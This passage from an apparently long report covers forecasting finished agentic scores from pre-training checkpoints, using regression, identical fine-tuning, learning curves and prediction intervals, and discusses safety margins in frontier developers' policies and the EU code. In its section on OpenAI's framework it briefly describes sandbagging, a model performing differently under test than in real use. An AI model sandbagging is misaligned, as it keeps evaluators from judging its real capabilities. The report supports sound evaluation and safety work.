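Here the checkpoint's scores clearly help predict the post-trained score, and two probes work better than one. But with both probes, the errors are almost 50% larger for models left out of the fit than for those included. More predictors would widen this gap. With nine predictors and a constant, a regression could match all ten post-trained scores exactly even if the predictors were random numbers.

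Leaving out one model at a time may also be too lenient, because removing one Nemotron model leaves the other two in the fit. If we remove all three together, their forecasts using both probes are 3, 3 and 10 points too high. All three errors could easily be in the same direction by chance, but they could also come from the data and training methods that the models share.

A common remedy for having many predictors is ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients that minimise

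Σᵢ (*S*ᵢ − *Ŝ*ᵢ)² + λ · Σⱼ βⱼ²

The second term penalises large coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) used ridge regression to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on 13 or 14 others. The average error, which varied by benchmark, fell from 11 to 21 points when the regression was fitted on one model to between 4 and 10 points when it was fitted on the largest number available, with very little improvement beyond 64 models. This is probably an easier task than forecasting through post-training, because the predictor and target scores come from the same version of each model. Even so, the regression needed several times as many models as there are public pairs in the NVIDIA study.

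Published accuracy figures also depend on which scores the researchers held out. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's scores and predicted them with a typical error of 7.6% of the true score. This test suits someone who wants to skip a few benchmarks on a released model, but it is too easy for a checkpoint, which has no post-trained scores to put in the fit. *SimBA* (2025) instead held out a fifth of the models entirely, and ridge regression still predicted their scores on the remaining benchmarks with very small errors. A developer needs a test that also holds out whole models, but predicts their post-trained scores from their base scores.

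### Three base models with identical fine-tuning

The developer can train a copy of the checkpoint for a short time and measure the result, instead of calculating what training would do. Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine tried a version of this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), using tasks on which small models score at chance and larger ones suddenly do better. Fine-tuning on a task let weaker models score above chance, and more fine-tuning data lowered the threshold further. They fitted a curve to this shift and used it to predict when models would pass the threshold without fine-tuning. In some cases the prediction held for models trained with up to four times as much compute as those used to fit the curve.

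They predicted the ordinary prompted score of a larger model, not the score of a finished agent. The nearest modern equivalent for agents is a comparison by Yu and colleagues, who ran identical SFT on three base models. Each trained for 1,000 steps (16.8 billion tokens) on the same internal data. The team then tested all three in the same scaffold with the same settings.

| Base model | Raw score (%) | After identical SFT (%) | Public post-trained version (%) | Gap from raw score | Gap from SFT score |
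|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0 | 28.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 10.3 |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0 | 53.1 | 60.5 | 60.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 61.2 | 69.2 | 49.0 | 8.0 |

The gap between raw and post-trained scores differs by up to 22 points across the three models, while the gap between SFT and post-trained scores differs by only 3. If we forecast each model's post-trained score using the average gap of the other two, the errors are 16, 17 and 1 points from the raw scores, and 2.6, 1.8 and 0.9 points from the SFT scores. Using log-odds makes little difference, because the SFT scores are far from both 0% and 100%.

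This is the strongest result for any of the four corrections on an agentic task. A plausible reason is that SFT teaches the base model to issue valid commands and finish a session, so formatting differences no longer dominate the score. The remaining gap comes from the rest of the recipe and differences in the test set-up.

Three models are still too few to show that the gap is constant. A score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so the true gaps could vary more than the measured ones do. Two of the three models are also NVIDIA's. The gap is also specific to this course of SFT. When Qin, Huang and colleagues gave the same Qwen base model a shorter course, it reached only 37.5%, almost 32 points below the public version. Adding 8 or 9 points to that score would have given a forecast of about 46%.

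The gap can even be negative. *No Second Run* checked its SFT mix by applying it to the Qwen3-30B-A3B base model and comparing the result with Qwen's post-trained version. The briefly fine-tuned copy scored higher on 10 of 13 benchmarks. A light SFT mix made in 2026 can be better than a full recipe from an earlier year, and then adding a positive constant to the score would make the forecast worse.

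The method also takes much more compute than running a benchmark. NVIDIA's SFT used more than twice as many tokens as one pass through the 801 team's mix. Running NVIDIA's SFT at 20 checkpoints would take 336 billion tokens, more than the 801 team used for both of its long-context stages. The developer would also need a collection of successful agent sessions. For a hacking test, those sessions would be successful attacks, and the fine-tuned copy might be dangerous enough to need strict security.

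### The slope of the learning curve

A single score after SFT doesn't show whether the model has finished improving. *No Second Run* therefore fits a learning curve to several checkpoints saved during SFT:

*s*(*N*) = *b* + *k* · log₁₀(*N*/*N*₀)

Here *N* is the amount of SFT, measured in steps of fixed size, and *N*₀ is the amount at the first SFT checkpoint tested. The intercept *b* is the fitted score at that checkpoint, and the slope *k* is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in SFT. The fit excludes the pre-SFT score, which could be low simply because of the answer format.

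To find how much SFT a model needs to reach a target score *s*\*, we can rearrange the formula:

*N*\* = *N*₀ · 10^((*s*\* − *b*)/*k*)

How much more SFT a model needs depends heavily on the slope, *k*. Gaining another 10 points takes about 14 times as much SFT if *k* is 8.62 and about 1,000 times as much if *k* is 3.33.

During SFT, 801-30B-A3B improved faster than Qwen3-30B-A3B on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly. After 55 steps, the 801 model scored 31.3% and Qwen3 scored 40.0%. The 801 model was ahead at every shared checkpoint from step 697 onwards, and after 3,485 steps it led by 48.7% to 46.3%. Adding the same constant to both scores at step 55 would have predicted that Qwen3 would finish 8.7 points ahead, but it finished 2.4 points behind.

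On SWE-bench Pro, the 801 model started higher and improved faster than Qwen3. It scored 27.0% after 30 steps and 43.4% after 1,922, while Qwen3 went from zero to 8.8%. A straight line from the 801 model's first score, with the fitted slope of 9.15, gives 43.5% at step 1,922, which is 0.1 points above the actual score.

The BFCL curves are less regular. If both models' first scores lay on their fitted lines, the lines would cross at around step 2,450, but the 801 model was already ahead at step 697. At least one of those first scores must have been some way off its line, so a developer shouldn't treat a single early score as the intercept. Qwen3 also scored zero on SWE-bench Pro at its first three checkpoints before starting to improve, a pattern that a straight line describes poorly.

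To use the curve as a correction, a developer could extend it to the planned amount of SFT and add a constant for RL and the final scaffold. Nobody has shown that this works. The line has no upper limit, so if extended far enough it will predict scores above 100%, and it can't be used to predict how much RL will add. The 801 team compared slopes across different models, one of them its own, and left testing the slopes on checkpoints of a single run to future work. It also didn't repeat the SFT with different random seeds, so we don't know how much a slope varies by chance.

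### Which problems will improve

Forecasting the result on each problem could be more informative than forecasting only the average. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) tested how accurately this can be done, using 18 post-training runs. Eight started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and ten from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The test used up to 1,532 competition problems and focused mainly on those that the starting model solved at least once but in less than about 10% of attempts.

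Duan first estimated how predictable the gains were. The method splits the runs from one starting model into two halves and measures the correlation *r* between their average gains on each problem. The reliability of the average over all the runs is then

*R* = 2*r*/(1 + *r*)

and no forecast made before training should correlate with that average at more than √*R*. This limit was about 0.9 for both starting models, so independent runs largely agreed on which problems would improve. But the gains from the two starting models correlated at only 0.25. Whether RL fixes a problem seems to depend mostly on the particular base model, and much less on the problem itself.

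Signals available before training captured only part of this pattern. They included the base model's success rate, the probability it gave to a correct solution, and a larger model's success rate. The best signal or combination explained 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one starting model and 24% for the other. For final accuracy, the figures were 54% and 58%. Final accuracy is easier to predict because it includes what the model could already do. A correction can therefore correlate strongly with finished scores and still predict the gap poorly.

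Another post-trained model predicted a run's gains better than the base model did. Duan compared each run's gains with those of a model that another group had trained from the same starting weights. The correlations averaged 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best signal from the base model. The other group's model was the better predictor for 17 of the 18 runs.

Part of that advantage came from shared noise. Both sets of gains subtract the same estimate of the base model's success rate, so an estimate that is low by chance makes both gains look bigger. When Duan used separate samples for the two estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, but still exceeded the 0.28 and 0.16 for the base-model signals.

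This is useful to someone post-training a popular open model again. It doesn't help with a base model that nobody has post-trained, which is what a developer usually has partway through pre-training. The developer could post-train an early checkpoint and use its gains to forecast those of a later one, but nobody has tested this. The low agreement between the two starting models suggests that the pattern could change as pre-training continues. Both models are also tiny by current standards, and all the problems are mathematical.

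In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a model's internal activity to predict which subjects SFT will affect. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks this activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. They put worked answers from the planned SFT data in the prompt, record which features change most, and then measure how active those features are on questions from other subjects. In one test, 57 of the 100 features that changed most with the prompt were also among the 100 that changed most after SFT.

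For SFT on 817 mathematics examples, the resulting score correlated above 0.7 with the actual changes across MMLU-Pro subjects. Zhang and colleagues tested three models that had already been instruction-tuned. The score indicates where performance is likely to change most, though not what the final score will be, so it could help a developer decide which tests to repeat after SFT.

### Stating a prediction interval

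A forecast needs a range as well as a central figure. For the fine-tuned copy, a standard 95% prediction interval is

*q* + *d* ± *t* · σ · √(1 + 1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of past models, σ is the standard deviation of their gaps, and *t* comes from Student's distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the square root allows for the new model's own variation, and 1/*n* allows for error in the average gap.

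For NVIDIA's three models, *d* is 8.6 points and σ is 1.5. With three models, *t* is 4.3, so the interval extends 7.6 points either side of the forecast. If a new checkpoint's copy scores 55% after the same SFT, the forecast is 63.6%, with an interval from 56% to 71%. With ten past models and the same spread, the interval would extend 3.6 points either side.

A safety decision calls for a one-sided upper bound. In this example, the 95% upper bound is 68.7% and the 99% upper bound is 75.9%. If the developer had promised stricter security at 65%, the central forecast would fall just below the threshold but both bounds would be above it.

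These figures assume that the gaps follow a normal distribution, and three models are too few to check that. Using the largest of the three past gaps as an upper limit avoids the assumption but gives a much weaker guarantee, because the next model's gap can have up to a 1 in 4 chance of exceeding it.

Regression with one predictor adds a term for how unusual the new checkpoint is, so the square root becomes

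√(1 + 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/Σᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²)

where *x̄* is the average of the past predictor scores *x*ᵢ. The best of Yu and colleagues' ten base models scored 46% on pass@32 with DeepSWE sessions. For a new checkpoint that scored 60%, the interval would be about a third wider than for an average one. Frontier developers will often face this, because their new models are meant to be better than all the old ones.

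The developer should publish the interval with the test, scaffold, token budget and kind of recipe it assumes, and state how many past models it is based on and how many companies made them. Once more models are finished, anyone can count how many scored above their bounds. If 3 out of 10 models score above their 95% bounds, the bounds were too low.

### Why a new recipe falls outside the fit

None of these intervals accounts for a new kind of post-training. The regression formula widens the interval when the checkpoint's score is unusual, but it has no term for an unusual post-training recipe.

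Forecasts based on an earlier model's post-training gain can be off by several points. Post-training added only 2.1 points to OLMo 2 32B's MMLU score. Adding the same amount to the base score of Olmo 3 32B, whose finished version reasons at length, gives a forecast that is 8 points too low. The two generations had nearly the same base score, so the developer could not have anticipated the error from the checkpoint's position in the fit.

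One possible fix is to add the post-training recipe to the regression, for example as the logarithm of RL compute. This requires data on past models with similar base scores and very different amounts of RL, and developers rarely publish those amounts. The regression also can't account for a new technique, since no past model has used it.

Developers can test how well their correction handles changes in post-training recipes by fitting it to models released before a certain date and forecasting the scores of later ones. This test is harder than leaving out models at random and closer to the real problem. If the later models keep scoring above their forecasts, recipes are improving faster than the correction allows.

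If the new post-training recipe already exists, the developer can apply it to an older base model whose post-trained score is known. The increase over that score directly measures how much the new recipe improves on the old one for that base model. The gain may be different for the new checkpoint, just as Singhal and colleagues' longer SFT helped one version of a Nemotron base model more than another.

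## Safety margins used in place of a correction

A developer who can't forecast the finished model's score can set an alert threshold well below the dangerous level. When a checkpoint's score reaches the threshold, the developer tests it more thoroughly or tightens security before training it further. The safety margin is the distance between the threshold and the dangerous level. It has to be wide enough that the model won't cross it before the next test, even if training and elicitation go better than expected.

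Let *m* be the measured score and *T* the score that stands for the dangerous level. The developer may continue as long as

*m* + *a*ₑ + *a*ₜ < *T*

Here *a*ₑ is an allowance for elicitation, which covers any extra capability that a better prompt, a better scaffold or some fine-tuning could still draw from the same weights. *a*ₜ is an allowance for further training before the next test. The alarm is therefore set at *T* − *a*ₑ − *a*ₜ.

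Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer treats 60% on a hacking test as dangerous and tests a briefly fine-tuned copy of each checkpoint. The developer allows 12 points for elicitation and 10 for further training, so it has to act once a copy scores 38%. The first copy scores 31% and passes, but the next scores 40% and the developer has to act. If the developer tested twice as often and needed to allow only 5 points for further training, the threshold would be 43% and the second copy would also pass.

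A safety margin only has to be large enough to cover any gain before the next test, while a forecast has to be close to the final score. But choosing a margin of 22 points assumes that no larger gain is plausible, and the evidence for that assumption comes from the same small set of past models that a forecast would use.

Safety margins also fail on raw agentic scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap on SWE-bench Verified was 80.6 points. With a margin that wide and a threshold of 60%, the alarm would be at about −21%, so every checkpoint would trigger it. After Yu and colleagues gave three base models the same SFT, the largest remaining gap was 10.3 points, and a margin of that size could still allow a useful alarm.

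### METR's protocol and Anthropic's sixfold buffer

METR recommended a margin in the example evaluation protocol it published in 2024. *Introducing METR's Autonomy Evaluation Resources* describes the protocol as a "beta" and METR's best guess at the time. It includes guidance on estimating a model's capabilities when elicitation may have fallen short. In its study of GPT-4 agents, METR gives two reasons for the margin. The developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, and reckless or malicious outsiders may improve it, particularly if they steal the weights.

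METR meant that study to help set the size of the margin. It measured gains of 26 points from OpenAI's post-training and 8 from METR's own work on the agent, which suggests that a base checkpoint needs a far wider margin than a tuned model. However, METR's tasks didn't test dangerous abilities. METR thought more room for improvement might remain on dangerous tasks, because they may be less like the tasks OpenAI had already optimised for.

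Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a numerical safety margin. The policy measured progress in effective compute, which multiplies growth in training compute by improvements in how efficiently developers use it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the early method involved a 6× buffer between the current model and a dangerous threshold, and 1% of compute for elicitation.

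If a developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of only 1.5 for everything else, including gains from post-training. Most of the post-training enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Anthropic's early policy called for separate tests every three months to catch these gains, but someone who stole the weights could make the same improvements between tests.

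Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024 because it had found that specific methods could go out of date, and that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to say precisely how big the buffer should be. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits some shortfalls under the old rules. In one domain, it had relied on observation and rough predictions rather than tests explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts, and one round of testing finished three days late.

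Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk, partly because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

### What the current policies require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, sets no buffer and no minimum amount of elicitation. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, but says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, cover publicly deployed models and any internally deployed models whose risks in certain areas significantly exceed those in earlier reports. They don't cover a checkpoint that nobody has started using for real work.

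OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies more directly to unfinished models. It provides for capability tests "before we deploy our models and during development". A model that reaches the High level needs strong safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified those safeguards. A misleadingly low checkpoint score could therefore delay precautions that OpenAI has promised to take during training.

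The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as regarding any one-time elicitation attempt as a lower bound on capability. The Preparedness Framework also covers sandbagging, where a model performs differently under test than in real use. In that case, OpenAI may use "a conservative upper bound" based on results without sandbagging. This is close to the bound a correction would supply, but the provision gives no number and no way to calculate one. In a separate document relating its practices to European and Californian law, OpenAI (2026) describes the framework as still the foundation.

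Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares developers' policies with the European code.

The European code contains the most explicit rule on margins. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of several uncertainties, among them:

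- "capability improvements after the time of assessment", which corresponds to *a*ₜ
- "under-elicitation of model evaluations", which corresponds to *a*ₑ
- the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is the record of past forecasting errors that a correction also needs.

The rule does not specify a number of points, a multiple of compute or a probability. The code is voluntary, as the European Commission explains, and companies can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Enforcement of the Act's rules for these models was due to begin in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

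The code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation doesn't apply to the "lighter-touch" tests that signatories must run at trigger points, such as a given amount of training compute. Signatories must run a full assessment that meets the requirement at least once before release, and may bring it forward if a light test gives cause for concern. The exception matters for checkpoints because a base checkpoint in an unsuitable scaffold could score zero on a light test and so raise no concern.

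A similar problem affects the code's rules on protecting weights from theft. A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of a model whose weights are already public. A developer who judged this from raw scores could wrongly exempt a strong checkpoint. The exemption refers to capabilities rather than scores, so the developer ought to compare the checkpoint after elicitation, but the code doesn't make this explicit.

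For full assessments, the code handles refusals by giving evaluators the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as one trained to be helpful without being trained to refuse. Samwald and colleagues also suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If training continues during those four weeks, *a*ₜ has to cover that time too.

Developers must explain their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must also describe how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how its capabilities may change. Regulators could use these reports to compare expected gains with actual ones, which outsiders can rarely do.

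### Astra's preliminary tests

In August 2026, OpenAI said the results of preliminary tests on its unreleased model Astra were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cybersecurity, as reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical, but it paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

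This has the effect of a safety margin without a number. OpenAI took precautions because it couldn't show that the model was below the Critical level, rather than waiting for proof that the model had reached it. A numerical margin would have been hard to apply because the Critical level is defined by a description, and somebody would first have to decide which test result matches it. In OpenAI's words, one way for a model to reach that level is to develop working attacks on unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".

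In its post on pacing development, OpenAI wrote that the precautions caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Monitoring alone used extra computation equal to roughly 20% of the inference being monitored.

The post gives no test scores for Astra, so readers can't tell how much the model's abilities changed between the preliminary tests and later ones. If the developer published scores for an early snapshot and the released model, both tested with the same scaffold and token budget and without refusals, other developers would have a measured gap for a dangerous ability. This would take little extra work, since the developer has already run the early test.

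### Forecasting the next round of enhancements

Part of the margin has to cover techniques nobody has invented yet. For SaferAI's risk assessment project, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast post-training enhancements improve. They extended the study by Davidson and colleagues and looked for a trend in compute-equivalent gain over time.

With a reliable trend, developers could estimate how much the margin should grow with the time it has to cover. Suppose, for illustration, that enhancements together become worth three times as much training compute each year. A developer who retests after six months needs a margin of about 1.7×. If the developer publishes the weights, people may still be improving the model three years later, and the margin has to be 27×. This is why Eli and Joel consider the trend especially relevant to open models and stolen ones, where the developer can't withdraw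 the model after a worrying test.

They call their estimates very rough, warn that the write-up contains "guess-work", and don't claim to have found a reliable trend. They conclude that the existing data are insufficient, and want experiments that measure how well different enhancements combine and that test dangerous abilities rather than averaging over all tasks.

### How wide to make the margin

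People who want narrower margins point to the harm false alarms can do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. An alarm that goes off for nearly every checkpoint is also uninformative. Testing more often would allow a narrower margin, but Anthropic found that its three-month schedule led teams to test frequently instead of developing better methods.

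The case against narrow margins is that they rely on gaps measured with old post-training recipes, and a new kind of RL could raise scores by more than any past model gained.

Some of the disagreement is about values, and better data wouldn't settle it. Let *p* be the chance that the model crosses the threshold before the next test, *L* the harm if it does so without precautions, and *C* the cost of taking them. If the precautions would prevent that harm, they are worthwhile when

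*p* · *L* > *C*

Someone who thinks the harm would be 10 times as bad as a delay should accept up to a 10% chance of it, while someone who thinks it would be 100 times as bad should accept only 1% and will want a wider margin on the same evidence. In the earlier example with three past models, moving from a 95% bound to a 99% bound raised the allowance from about 14 points to 21.

I think the case for wide margins during training is stronger, provided that the first response to an alarm is cheap. Fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint and testing it properly costs far less than stopping the run, and it replaces most of the guesswork about elicitation with a measurement. The developer can save the expensive precautions for a checkpoint that still looks dangerous after that test.

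Developers can also rely less on the margin by taking some precautions whatever the score. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should take place without live internet access and that models must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Underestimating a checkpoint's capabilities does less harm if every checkpoint is already in a secure sandbox. But this protection covers only what the model does inside the developer's systems. Whether to release the weights, and how strongly to guard them against theft, still depends on an estimate of what other people could get the model to do.
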